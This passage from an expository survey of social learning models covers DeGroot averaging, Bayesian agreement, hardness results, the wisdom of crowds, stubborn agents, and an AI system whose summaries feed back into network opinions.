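In the second round the centre gives a weight of one fifth to each of its four neighbours' opinions, and half of each of those opinions is the centre's own signal. The centre's signal therefore gets a weight of 1/10 through each neighbour and 1/25 through the centre's own previous opinion, for a total of 44%. A's signal gets 1/10 through A's opinion and 1/25 through the centre's previous opinion, for a total of 14%. The centre's opinion is now as accurate as a plain average of 3.7 signals instead of 5.

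A does gain from further rounds, because the signals of B, C and D can reach A only through the centre. But the averaging that spreads these signals to A also distorts the opinion the centre already had. An opinion is a single number with no record of the signals behind it, so nobody can take out the part they have already counted.

A related model in *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018) shows most clearly how people count the same signal more than once. People in this model report how confident they are as well as what they think. They combine their neighbours' beliefs by Bayes' rule, but treat those beliefs as independent evidence in every round. After t rounds, the number of times one person has counted another's signal equals the number of t-step paths between them. After two rounds, the person at the centre of the star has counted their own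 signal five times and each of the others twice, so they believe they have thirteen independent signals when there are only five.

This rule differs from DeGroot's and produces different long-run weights. The centre ends up with a third of the influence, so the agreed opinion is as accurate as an average of 4.5 signals. People also grow more confident with every round, until they are certain of an answer that is probably wrong. The DeGroot model cannot represent this overconfidence because it treats each opinion as a number, with no measure of confidence.

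In Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan's model, better information can make the group less accurate. Suppose ten people form a star network in which the nine outer people have signals of variance σ² and the centre has no information. The centre only passes on what it hears, and the group reaches a variance of σ²/9. If the centre gets a signal as good as the others', the variance rises to σ²/8, because the centre now also spreads its own opinion. Giving the centre a signal helps the group only if that signal is well above average quality.

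Acemoglu and colleagues find a similar loop when an AI system trains on people's current opinions and feeds a summary back to them. The summary then affects the opinions the system trains on next. Some choices of training weights reduce the learning gap across a broad range of networks if the system retrains slowly enough, but virtually none do if it retrains too quickly.

### Yes-or-no questions

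Variance is a natural measure of accuracy for estimates, but people often want to settle a question with only two answers. Mossel and Tamuz study the DeGroot rule for such questions. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each person's signal is independently right with probability q, above one half. People average as before, and the group's answer is the agreed opinion rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. Mossel and Tamuz prove that the group is most likely to be right when everyone has equal influence.

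Their argument rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about the best way to choose between two hypotheses. When both are equally likely at the outset, the best method is to pick the one under which the observed data were more probable. Suppose k of the n signals are 1. This pattern has probability qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ if the state is 1, and (1 − q)ᵏqⁿ⁻ᵏ if it is 0. The first divided by the second is

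(q/(1 − q))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ,

which is greater than 1 exactly when more than half of the signals are 1. No method of any kind can therefore beat a majority vote. With equal influence, the agreed opinion is the share of signals that are 1, and rounding it gives the majority's answer.

In the star, the centre's weight of 5/13 and any one other person's weight of 2/13 add up to more than half. The group therefore follows the centre's signal unless all four others have the opposite signal. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the group's opinion is right about 77% of the time, compared with about 84% for a majority vote, so the star loses about half of the improvement that a majority vote gives over a single signal.

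On yes-or-no questions, the group can be as accurate as a majority vote even if influence is not exactly equal, because only the rounded answer matters. If the centre had 24% of the influence and the other four people 19% each, any three people would still outvote the other two.

### The condition for losing nothing

Numerical estimates have no such margin. Golub and Jackson report Theorem 2 of DeMarzo and colleagues, which states that a group of fixed size aggregates its information optimally if and only if the weights satisfy a "knife-edge restriction".

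For equally precise signals, the equation s = sT shows what this requires. The agreed opinion is efficient only if every influence weight is 1/n. Putting 1/n in place of every weight gives

1 = T₁ⱼ + T₂ⱼ + … + Tₙⱼ

for each person j. Everyone must receive exactly as much attention in total as they give, which is always 1. In the star, the centre receives 1/5 from itself and 1/2 from each of the others, or 2.2 in all, while each of the others receives only 0.7. With unequal precisions, the attention a person receives, after multiplying each listener's share by that listener's precision, must add up to the person's own precision.

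These are exact equalities, one for each person, and people who decide separately whom to listen to have no reason to choose weights that satisfy them. If one person in a balanced group shifts a little attention from one friend to another, the group is no longer balanced. However, the star network could meet the condition with different weights, and both Como and colleagues and *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) describe people who reach efficient weights by choosing them for accuracy.

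When links are mutual and people weight equally, influence is proportional to degree, so networks in which everyone has the same degree meet the condition automatically. This holds for a group in which everyone hears everyone, and equally for the ring. When degrees differ, the effective number of signals is

n/(1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of the degrees divided by their mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, a fifth of the signals go to waste, and if the two are equal, half do. Most social networks include some people with many more contacts than others, so most of them lose something.

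A group that narrowly misses the condition loses little accuracy, though. If half the group had 10% more influence than 1/n and the other half 10% less, the variance would be only 1% higher than the minimum. The theorem shows whether a group loses any accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on how unequal influence is.

Accuracy also does not depend on how quickly people agree. The star of 101 people agrees as quickly as the star of five, but its final estimate is only as accurate as the average of 8.5 signals. The ring of 100 people reaches an estimate as accurate as the average of all 100 signals, but disagreement there can take about 3,500 rounds to fall below 1% of its original size, compared with seven in either star.

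## What fully rational people would do on the same network

After one round of averaging, the centre of the star holds 50, the plain average of all five signals. The DeGroot rule then moves the centre to 53, but a rational person would stay at 50, because the neighbours' next reports only mix signals that the centre has already heard.

When A hears the centre's 50, A knows it is the average of five signals, which must add up to 250. A's own 40 and the centre's earlier 60 account for 100, so the signals of B, C and D add up to 150. A can't tell which of them had which signal, but doesn't need to, because the best estimate is the average the centre just reported. B, C and D reason the same way. All four copy the centre, so everyone has the efficient estimate after two rounds.

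| Round | Centre, rational | Centre, DeGroot | D, rational | D, DeGroot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 53 | 50 | 53.75 |
| 3 | 50 | 52.1 | 50 | 53.38 |
| Long run | 50 | 52.31 | 50 | 52.31 |

### Working back from opinions to signals

*Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators* (Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz, 2010) shows how people could do this on any connected network of mutual links. The signals are normally distributed around the state with equal variance, and nobody has any other information. In every round people report the mean of their beliefs, and they remember every report they have heard.

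Every opinion in this model is a weighted sum of the original signals, with weights that add up to 1. That is true at the start, and an estimate built from such opinions has the same form. Anyone who knows the network can work out the weights in advance, without knowing a single signal, and can therefore work out how the errors in any two reports are correlated. The Bayesian estimate is the combination of remembered reports with the smallest variance. If C is the table of covariances between the reports and **1** is a column of ones, the weights on the reports are

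γ = **1**ᵀC⁻¹ / (**1**ᵀC⁻¹**1**).

These weights also add up to 1, so a Bayesian agent takes weighted averages too. But the weights change from round to round, apply to old reports as well as new ones, and can be negative.

Suppose five people stand in a line with signals 40, 45, 60, 50 and 55, and each hears the people next to them. After one round the second person holds (40 + 45 + 60)/3, or about 48.3, and the fourth holds (60 + 50 + 55)/3 = 55. Each of these opinions stands for three signals, and both include the middle person's 60. To get the average of all five signals, the middle person multiplies each opinion by three, adds them, subtracts the 60 that appears twice, and divides by five:

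(3 × 48.3 + 3 × 55 − 60)/5 = 50.

The weights are 3/5, 3/5 and −1/5, with the −1/5 on the person's own first opinion. The DeGroot rule with equal weights would give 51.7, because the 60 is also part of the middle person's own latest opinion and so counts three times.

DeMarzo and colleagues had already proved that Bayesian agents in this setting all end up with the efficient estimate, and Mossel and colleagues give a short argument for it. In every round, each person's best estimate puts a weight of at least 1/N on their own signal, where N is the number of people. Once everyone holds the same estimate, that estimate must give each of the N signals a weight of at least 1/N. The weights add up to 1, so each is exactly 1/N.

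They also show that this takes at most 2N·D rounds, where N is the number of signals and D is the largest distance between two people in the network. A person's estimate changes only if they hear something that no combination of earlier reports could have given them, which can happen at most N times. Once anyone's estimate stays the same for 2D rounds, the whole group has finished. The bound is often very loose, allowing 20 rounds for the star of five, which needs two. On networks without loops, and on some highly symmetrical ones, D rounds are enough. The ring of 100 people is one of the symmetrical networks, so it would reach the exact average in 50 rounds, whereas the DeGroot rule can take about 3,500 to remove 99% of the disagreement. The star of 101 would need only two rounds, and its estimate would use all 101 signals instead of the equivalent of 8.5.

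The calculation requires people to know who listens to whom and that everybody else reasons in the same way. DeMarzo and colleagues considered the first requirement unrealistic. Mossel and colleagues reply that people need only the covariances between their neighbours' estimates, which they might learn by other means. Without either kind of knowledge, A could not tell whether A was the centre's only contact or part of the star, because the centre moves from 60 to 50 in both cases. A's best estimate would be 50 either way, but its variance would be σ²/2 in the first case and σ²/5 in the second, so A would not know how far to move if new evidence turned up.

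### Agreement without full information

Rational people also agree under much more general conditions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Having the same prior means that they assigned the same probabilities before receiving any private information. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

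The proof uses averages. Let E be the set of situations that are possible given what the two commonly know, and suppose they commonly know that the first person's probability for the event is p and the second's is q. The first person then assigns the event probability p in every situation in E, whatever their private information. Averaging over that information gives the event probability p given E. The same reasoning for the second person gives q. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability given E, so p = q.

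*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities. Each statement rules out the situations in which the speaker would have said something else. If the number of situations is finite, their statements eventually rule out nothing new, and the two agree.

Fully rational people treat each other's opinions as evidence instead of averaging them. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, so they may have seen the same one. Both see heads, and both believe with 90% probability that the coin favours heads. When Benjamin hears Abigail's 90%, he moves to about 94%, because she may have seen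 the other flip. Under the DeGroot rule, they would both stay at 90%.

Two rational people may repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. A transcript of opinions is therefore not enough to show that two people reason badly. We can tell that the centre of the star is wrong to move to 53 only because the example specifies the network and the source of each signal.

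People can also agree without having used everything they know between them. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the results match. Each says 1/6 whatever they rolled, so neither learns anything from the other. Their agreement is common knowledge, but they could settle the question by telling each other their rolls.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases have probability zero if one draws the prior at random. The review explains why with slightly unfair dice, whose six faces all have different probabilities between 16.4% and 17%. Each person's probability that the rolls match now reveals which number they rolled. This works only if people report and notice differences as small as that between 16.4% and 16.5%. If they rounded to the nearest percent, their reports would reveal little more than they would with fair dice.

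Mossel and Tamuz prove that if a question has a yes-or-no answer and signals are independent given that answer, people who agree on a probability hold the one they would have reached by sharing every signal. The dice fail this condition because, when the rolls match, each determines the other. Weaker conditions are not always enough. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example in which two people want to know whether their private bits match. Both see a coin flip that makes a match either 90% or 10% likely, and the flip provides most of the useful information. They agree at once on that probability, although comparing their bits would give them the answer.

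The theorem also requires people to agree on probabilities, not only on what to do. Mossel and Tamuz describe a large population where everyone has a signal that is right two times in three. The first hundred people form a senate, which pools its members' signals perfectly and announces the more likely answer. Everyone then follows the senate, because a single signal can't outweigh its decision. They all agree, but a population of a million is no more likely to be right than one of two hundred.

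### How hard the reasoning is

Two people can come close to agreement without exchanging many messages, but working out what each message implies is hard. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that two people who trade estimates of one quantity come within ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order 1/(ε²δ).

Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, gave the first rigorous proof that this can be intractable. In their model the state and the signals take finitely many values, and in every round people announce either the state they think is more likely or their exact probabilities. The calculation is easy in the first round, because each announcement reveals one signal and people can add up the evidence. By the second round it can already be NP-hard, so a fast method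 for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none known.

The construction starts from a map of towns and roads. One person lives in each town and has a signal of 0 or 1. One person watches each road, has no signal, and hears the people at its two ends. Hązła and colleagues choose the strength of the signals so that a road watcher announces 1 if at least one of those two people has a 1. A final observer hears every road watcher announce 1, and so knows that each road has a 1 at one end or both. The observer wants to know how many towns have a 1, since each 1 is evidence that the state is 1. If 85% of the towns are enough to include an end of every road, the observer should be almost certain that the state is 0, once another person's evidence for 0 is taken into account. If 99.9% of the towns are needed, the observer should be almost certain that the state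 is 1. Telling these two kinds of map apart is known to be NP-hard.

So even a rough approximation is infeasible in such cases. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, considers more rounds of conversation and proves that the observer's task becomes as hard as working out who wins certain games under perfect play. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder still. The obvious method is to list every possible combination of signals and cross out those that conflict with what the observer has heard. With yes-or-no signals, there are 32 combinations for five people and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

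These results concern only the worst case, on networks built for the purpose and with patterns of signals that almost never occur. Hązła and colleagues leave open whether typical cases are hard. They also identify networks where the calculation is easy, such as those in which people hear directly from everyone who could influence them indirectly. And the results don't apply to normally distributed signals, for which each round takes only some standard matrix arithmetic. A computer can do that for a thousand people, but a person in conversation probably can't.

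### Learning the weights from experience

Since 2025 several papers have studied how much people can achieve with less than Bayesian reasoning. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) replaces Bayesian agents with learners who use regression, a standard method for fitting a prediction formula to past cases. The learners act in order, and nobody hears back from anyone they have influenced. Each sees some of the facts about a case and the predictions of the learners they listen to, and gives these the weights that would have best predicted past outcomes.

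Passing on predictions can lose information here too. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two numbers, and the first number alone doesn't help predict it. A learner who sees only the first number always predicts the outcome's average. The next learner sees only the second number and that prediction, which adds nothing useful, so half of the outcome's variance remains unexplained. But a third learner who sees the first number can combine it with the second learner's prediction to get the outcome exactly right.

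Kearns and colleagues generalise this. If every M consecutive learners in a chain of length D together see all the facts, the last learner's error exceeds that of the best linear formula by at most an amount of order M/√D. Errors never grow along the chain, because each learner could copy the one before. A long enough chain must therefore contain a stretch where the error hardly falls and the predictions hardly change. Each learner in that stretch has made the best use they can of their own facts, and their predictions are nearly the same, so none of those facts could improve the prediction much.

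The length of the chain is essential. Kearns and colleagues also construct cases where a hub makes a substantial error even though it hears from people who together see every fact. The person at the centre of the five-person star avoids this error because each signal is a usable estimate of the state by itself.

Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample and Communication-Efficient Networked Information Aggregation*, found a gap in the original proof for learners with limited data and supplied a different one. Their bound has an extra term that depends on the number of past cases and doesn't disappear as the chain gets longer. *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (2026) extends the model to yes-or-no outcomes. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) shows that a designer who chooses the network can avoid any loss, even if each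 learner hears from at most three others. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) requires only that people's predictions satisfy conditions related to calibration, such as that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This is enough to recover versions of the agreement theorem and, under further conditions, to pool everyone's information.

People who use regression don't need to know the network, because past cases show how their neighbours' errors are related. If the people in the star had estimated many quantities together and later found out the true values, A could learn from the record that the centre's first-round opinion deserves all the weight in round two, and the centre could learn that its neighbours' first-round opinions deserve none. Neither would arrive at the DeGroot rule, which uses the same weights in both rounds. But they would need a long record, which people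 discussing a one-off question don't have.

### What infeasibility excuses

It would be unfair to call people irrational for failing to do a calculation that no computer can do. This excuses someone in a large, tangled network who can't tell which opinions are new and which repeat earlier ones. It doesn't excuse the DeGroot rule in the setting where economists usually study its accuracy, with independent numerical signals and a known network, because the exact answer there is easy to compute.

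The hardness results also weaken a common defence of the rule, which is that it approximates Bayesian reasoning. Where even a rough approximation is NP-hard, no rule as simple as DeGroot's can provide one in every case. The DeGroot rule may still come close on ordinary networks, but that needs a separate argument.

In the star, the rational choice also takes less work than the DeGroot rule. The centre only has to keep its opinion unchanged. It can suspect that it should do so without a map of the network, because each neighbour has moved exactly halfway towards the centre's first opinion, as they would if they had heard nobody else. If the centre stays at 50 while the other four go on averaging mechanically, each of them halves their distance from 50 in every round, and the whole group converges to the efficient estimate.

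Even when people can't work out the Bayesian answer, they still have many easy rules to choose from. They could average once and stop, which would leave the centre with the efficient estimate but D stuck at 57.5. They could give their neighbours less weight in each round, or copy whoever has the most contacts. All of these take about as much arithmetic as the DeGroot rule or less, so the difficulty of being Bayesian can't be the reason for choosing the DeGroot rule over them.

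## When the loss of accuracy disappears in large groups

Another defence of the DeGroot rule is that its errors stop mattering in large enough groups, which is true for some networks but not others. A ring of a million people agrees on the plain average of their signals, which is almost exactly the true state, but a star of the same size is no more accurate than the average of nine signals. Golub and Jackson worked out what separates the two cases.

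"Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds" considers the opinions that groups reach after they finish averaging, in a sequence of ever larger networks. The sequence is "wise" if, for any margin of error, the chance that anyone's final opinion misses the state by more than that margin goes to zero as the group grows. The signals must be independent, right on average and within fixed limits, and their variances must not fall towards zero. Under these conditions, the sequence is wise if and only if the largest influence weight goes to zero.

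### Why the largest influence weight decides the matter

Let M be the largest influence weight in the group and V the highest variance of any signal. Since no sᵢ exceeds M and no σᵢ² exceeds V, the variance of the agreed opinion satisfies

s₁²σ₁² + … + sₙ²σₙ² ≤ MV(s₁ + … + sₙ) = MV.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a random quantity lies more than ε from its mean is at most its variance divided by ε². The chance of missing the state by more than ε is therefore at most MV/ε², which goes to zero if M goes to zero.

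For the other direction, suppose that one person's influence never falls below 1/3. However many people join, that person's error adds at least a ninth of their signal's variance to the variance of the agreed opinion. Because all signals lie within fixed limits, errors in the agreed opinion can't grow without bound, so its variance can stay this high only if sizeable errors keep happening with some minimum probability. This half of the proof needs the assumption that the signals' variances stay above a fixed positive level, because a group that followed one perfectly informed person would always be right.

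The same inequalities also bound accuracy in groups of a fixed size. If the signals are equally precise, the effective number of signals is between 1/M and 1/M². For example, if the most influential person has 1% of the influence, the agreed opinion is as accurate as an average of 100 to 10,000 signals.

When links are mutual and everyone gives equal weight to each of their contacts, including themselves, M is the largest degree divided by the sum of all degrees. In a star, M approaches a third as the group grows, so the star is not wise. A person can have many contacts without having much influence. For example, if everybody hears everybody, each person has n contacts but only 1/n of the influence. A hub that joins a ring of a million people has about 0.03% of the influence if it exchanges opinions with 1,000 of them, and a fifth if it exchanges opinions with all of them.

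### Prominent groups

Influence can also concentrate in a small group. Suppose that every reader gives at least a tenth of their attention to the same five columnists, though readers may divide it among the five differently. Let B be the columnists' combined influence. The readers have the remaining 1 − B and pass on at least a tenth of it to the columnists, so B ≥ (1 − B)/10, and B is at least 1/11. Even if the five share this influence equally, the agreed opinion can't be more accurate than the average of 605 signals, however many readers there are.

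Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if it keeps at least some fixed share of everybody's attention as the network grows. They prove that a sequence of networks is not wise if it has a prominent group of bounded size. The attention can be indirect, as when people listen to friends who read the columnists, because the same calculation applies to shares of attention traced back over several rounds.

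Wisdom can also fail without an obvious prominent group. In the line where everyone gives three quarters of their attention to the person ahead, the person at the front has about two thirds of the influence, although their opinion takes many rounds to reach the back of a long line. Golub and Jackson therefore state two conditions that together guarantee wisdom. The first, balance, is that no small group receives unboundedly more attention from outsiders than it gives them. The star violates it, because the centre receives a total of (n − 1)/2 from the others and gives them less than 1. The second, dispersion, is that every group above a certain size gives at least some minimum attention to society at large. The line violates it, because its first twenty people hear only one another and the twenty-first. Golub and Jackson admit that both conditions can be hard to check for particular networks.

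### Nearly right without being efficient

A group can be wise without being efficient, because wisdom only requires the error to vanish as the group grows. DeMarzo and colleagues' theorem, with its knife-edge restriction on the weights, is about efficient groups, which lose no accuracy at all. If the standard deviation of a group's degrees is half their mean, for example, the group loses the equivalent of a fifth of its signals at every size, but its error still goes to zero.

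A large group can waste much more of its information and still reach an accurate opinion. If one person in a million has 1% of the influence and the rest share the remainder equally, the agreed opinion is as accurate as the average of about 9,900 signals. The group wastes 99% of its information, but its typical error is only about a hundredth of a single person's. Someone who follows the DeGroot rule in such a group has little to gain from a cleverer method. This is a reason to tolerate the rule but not to prefer it, since someone who ignored the discussion and copied a friend at the end would do equally well.

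The group also has to finish averaging, which can take a long time. A ring of a million people would need about 350 billion rounds to remove 99% of its disagreement. Individual opinions become accurate well before that. After 100 rounds in any large ring, each person's opinion is as accurate as the average of about 29 signals. More generally, Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* that every person's opinion converges to the state in infinite connected networks where nobody has more than a fixed number of contacts.

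### When most people start without an opinion

The theorem assumes that everyone has a signal, but news often starts with a few people. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2019) change the rule so that people average only the opinions of neighbours who have one. Somebody without an opinion adopts the average of what they hear. The signals therefore spread through the network first, and people start averaging where different signals meet.

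A person's influence then depends mainly on how many people first hear the news through them. Suppose that 100 people stand in a line and only the first and the eleventh have signals. Everyone from the seventh person onwards hears the eleventh person's opinion first, so that opinion ends up with about 95% of the influence. Although the two signals are equally good, the agreed opinion is hardly more accurate than one of them alone. A signal's weight is roughly the share of all links held by people who are closer to its owner than to anyone else who started with a signal. People who are about equally close to two owners may hear both signals at about the same time, which makes the exact weight harder to calculate.

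In some networks a single signal determines almost everyone's opinion, although nobody has more than three contacts. Banerjee and colleagues construct one from a large circle of people around a branching tree, with spokes linking the tree's outer branches to the circle. As the network grows, nearly everyone is on the circle and the spokes get further apart, while the route through the tree stays short. With twenty levels of branching, neighbouring spokes are about 3,300 people apart, but crossing the tree takes only about 40 steps. If five people on the circle have signals, the one closest to a spoke typically gets their opinion into the tree a few hundred rounds before anybody else. That opinion then comes out at every other spoke and reaches almost the whole circle first. If everyone had a signal, the same network would be wise.

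More regular networks do much better. Banerjee and colleagues prove that on rings, grids and similar networks, the variance of the agreed opinion is at most a constant multiple of the variance of the plain average of the signals. On a large ring with 20 signals in random places, the agreed opinion is about as accurate as the average of 14 signals. Adding random long-distance links doesn't change the result, because they help every signal spread.

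To see which case is more realistic, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues simulated the rule on the household networks of 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. The published version, *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2021), reports an average information loss of 22.4%, which rises to 34.4% when the signals start close together. In the 2019 version, losses varied widely between villages, from 33% at the 25th percentile to 13% at the 75th. The networks are real but the behaviour is simulated, so these figures show how much information would be lost if the villagers followed the rule.

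Clustering of informed people reduces accuracy because those in the middle of a cluster have no uninformed neighbours to pass their signals to. Suppose that on a very large ring everyone in two distant neighbourhoods of 50 people has a signal and nobody else does. The agreed opinion depends almost entirely on the four people at the edges of the neighbourhoods. People also can't tell from the agreed opinion whether it rests on three signals or thirty. They could find out by passing on the names of the original sources, but that becomes laborious when there are many.

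### People who never update

One person who never updates eventually brings any connected group to their own opinion, however large the group is, as A did in the star by holding on to 40. Amir and colleagues call such a person a bot, and note that small errors in how people perceive each other's opinions can do similar damage. If the centre of the five-person star hears every neighbour's opinion as half a point higher than it is, the group's opinion eventually rises by about 0.15 points each round, without limit.

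The size of the group gives some protection by slowing the process down. In each round, a stubborn person can move the weighted average of opinions by at most their original influence weight times the widest gap between opinions. Suppose a million people with equal influence have agreed on 50 when one of them switches permanently to 60. The group needs at least 500,000 rounds to reach 55. A stubborn person at the centre of a star, by contrast, moves everyone else halfway in the first round.

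As a remedy, Amir and colleagues propose that people ignore small disagreements. Each person compares their earlier opinion with the average of their neighbours' opinions. If the two differ by no more than a small amount ε, they return to their earlier opinion. Otherwise, they move only far enough to be within ε of the average. Suppose everyone on a ring holds 50 except one bot at 60, and ε is 1. The bot's neighbours settle at about 54.7 and the next person on each side at about 51.3. The third person on each side hears an average of about 50.7, which is within 1 of 50, so the bot's influence ends there. Under the DeGroot rule, everyone would end up at 60.

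In *Granular DeGroot dynamics*, the published version (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2025), people instead round each average to a fraction with a fixed denominator, so a weak pull disappears in the rounding. The 2021 paper proves that, for any required accuracy, all but a bounded number of people learn the state with high probability if ε is small enough. This remains true with a bounded number of bots, and if everyone else misperceives opinions by up to 0.9ε.

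In return, people give up exact agreement, since they ignore small differences. The proof also assumes limits on how many contacts each person has and on how fast the number of people within r steps grows with r. It therefore excludes branching trees, where a bot can reach many people in a few steps. Households in the Indian villages are on average fewer than three links apart, so the result may not apply to networks like theirs.

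### Networks that change from round to round

People don't listen to the same friends in the same proportions every time. *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks* (Mudekereza, 2025) lets the weight matrix vary at random, with probabilities that stay the same over time. Influence weights then depend on who happened to hear whom, and the group is wise if and only if the expected value of the largest influence weight goes to zero as the group grows. When links are mutual, this means that the largest degree divided by the sum of degrees must go to zero on average.

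Randomness can help a group that would otherwise never agree. Suppose people in a ring always adopt the next person's opinion, so the opinions go round forever. Mudekereza shows that the group agrees and is wise if everybody instead keeps a random share of their own opinion in each round, with all shares between 0 and 1 equally likely. The distribution of influence in this example implies that the agreed opinion of 100 people is on average as accurate as the average of about 67 signals.

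The same kind of randomness can harm a group that already works well. In another of Mudekereza's examples, the shares of attention vary around a fixed average, and a number ε measures how closely they follow it. If everyone gets equal attention on average, the agreed opinion is never more accurate than the average of 1 + ε signals, however large the group. With ε = 20, the limit is 21 signals. In a very large group with a fixed ε, each person gives nearly all their attention each round to a single randomly chosen person, so some signals spread through repeated copying and others die out. Mudekereza contrasts these mixed results with an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, which concluded that large groups with randomly changing networks almost always fail to learn the truth. The examples suggest that whether a large group learns the truth depends on how erratic people's attention is.

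### When people choose how much to learn

Large groups may also have worse signals if people have to pay for precision, as they do in Kumar's model. Person i's signal adds sᵢ²/qᵢ to the variance of the agreed opinion, where qᵢ is its precision. Suppose that precision costs κ per unit, as when someone buys independent observations at a fixed price. Person i then chooses qᵢ to minimise

sᵢ²/qᵢ + κqᵢ,

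which gives qᵢ = sᵢ/√κ. Each person's precision is proportional to their influence, so the agreed opinion makes the best use of the signals that people have bought. But its variance is

s₁²/q₁ + … + sₙ²/qₙ = √κ(s₁ + … + sₙ) = √κ,

which depends on neither the network nor the number of people. A million people who each buy a little information are exactly as accurate as one person who has to rely on themselves.

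Under Kumar's own assumption that a signal's cost is proportional to one over its standard deviation, larger groups are less accurate. If everyone has equal influence, the variance of the agreed opinion grows with the cube root of the group's size, so it doubles when the group becomes eight times as large. People buy too little accuracy because everyone benefits from an accurate signal but only its owner pays for it. A planner who minimised everyone's total losses would have each person divide their signal's standard deviation by the cube root of the group's size. The variance of the agreed opinion would then halve when the group became eight times as large.

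Golub and Jackson's theorem doesn't apply in these cases because the signals get worse without limit as the group grows. It would apply again if everybody also had some information of a fixed minimum quality without having to work for it. The crowd's wisdom therefore depends on people having such information or some other reason to find things out.

### An AI system that averages opinions

The AI system in Acemoglu and colleagues' model updates its output a(t) in each round to

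a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)(α₁p₁(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t)),

where αᵢ is person i's share of the training data and ρ, between 0 and 1, is higher for a system that updates more slowly. People then give some weight β to the system's output and the rest to their usual average. The system has no signal of its own. Its first output is a weighted average of everyone's signals, which it collects before people have started to influence one another.

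In the star, suppose everyone gives the system a weight of one fifth and it trains on all five people equally. The group agrees on 52.3 without the system, 52.0 with a fast system (ρ = 0.1) and 50.8 with a slow one (ρ = 0.9). As ρ approaches 1, the agreed opinion approaches the efficient estimate of 50. A slow system is more useful here because its output stays close to its first summary, which it made while the opinions were still independent signals. A fast system soon picks up the excess influence of the centre and passes it on.

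An AI system that everybody consults is prominent in any population. In the slow case above, its first output has two thirds of the influence on the agreed opinion. This is harmless if the training data represent a large population evenly, because no individual's signal then counts for much. But a person who supplies 3% of the data has at least 2% of the influence, however large the population is.

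Acemoglu and colleagues found that virtually no training weights help when the system updates too quickly and the designer doesn't know the network. In their model, a majority and a minority each listen mostly to their own members, and the designer must choose weights that reduce the learning gap for a range of degrees of separation between the groups and for every pattern of reliance on the system. This is a demanding test, and a fast system can still help in a known network, as it does slightly in the star.

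The analysis also covers training data that favour one group when both groups rely on the system equally. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, giving it more than 80% of the training weight always widens the learning gap, and the gap grows as the groups become more separate. Favouring the minority can help, but when reliance on the system is low, it helps only at intermediate levels of separation. It overcorrects if the groups mix freely, and it gives the minority's views too much weight if the groups barely listen to each other.

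The last part of the model has two topics, and each group has signals about only one of them. Separate systems, each trained on the group that knows its topic, always make people more accurate than having no system. Replacing them with a single system that uses the same training weights for both topics makes the group less accurate on at least one. This result depends on the model giving people who know nothing about a topic a starting opinion of 0, which their neighbours average in as if it were information. The whole learning gap in this part of the model comes from those zeros. If people ignored neighbours who had no opinion, as they do in Banerjee and colleagues' model, the separate systems would have no gap to close.

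## Averaging as statistical estimation that ignores repetition

The accuracy of large groups gives people a reason to tolerate the DeGroot rule, but justifying the rule in terms of utility requires showing that averaging is their best choice. A standard exercise in statistics shows this for the first round.

Suppose person i wants to minimise the expected squared error of their estimate and knows nothing about the state except the signals they hear. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and person i believes that person j's signal has precision πᵢⱼ, which is zero for anyone i does not listen to. If the state is θ, the probability density of the signals that i hears is proportional to

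exp(−½[πᵢ₁(p₁(0) − θ)² + … + πᵢₙ(pₙ(0) − θ)²]).

Person i had no earlier reason to favour any value of θ, so by Bayes' rule their beliefs about θ are proportional to the same expression. Collecting the terms in θ turns it into a normal distribution with precision Πᵢ = πᵢ₁ + … + πᵢₙ and mean

(πᵢ₁p₁(0) + … + πᵢₙpₙ(0))/Πᵢ.

Someone who faces a squared penalty reports the mean of their beliefs, so this is person i's best estimate. It is the DeGroot rule with

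Tᵢⱼ = πᵢⱼ/Πᵢ.

The weight i puts on person j is the precision i attributes to j's signal, divided by the total precision i attributes to all the signals i hears. Golub and Jackson, who take this set-up from DeMarzo and colleagues, point out that these perceived precisions may differ from the true ones. In the star, if everyone perceives the signals as equally precise, the centre puts a weight of one fifth on each signal it hears, and the others put one half on each. If A wrongly believed that the centre's signal was nine times as precise as A's own, A would give it a weight of 9/10. The variance of A's estimate would then be 0.82σ² instead of 0.5σ², even though A's weights would be optimal given A's beliefs.

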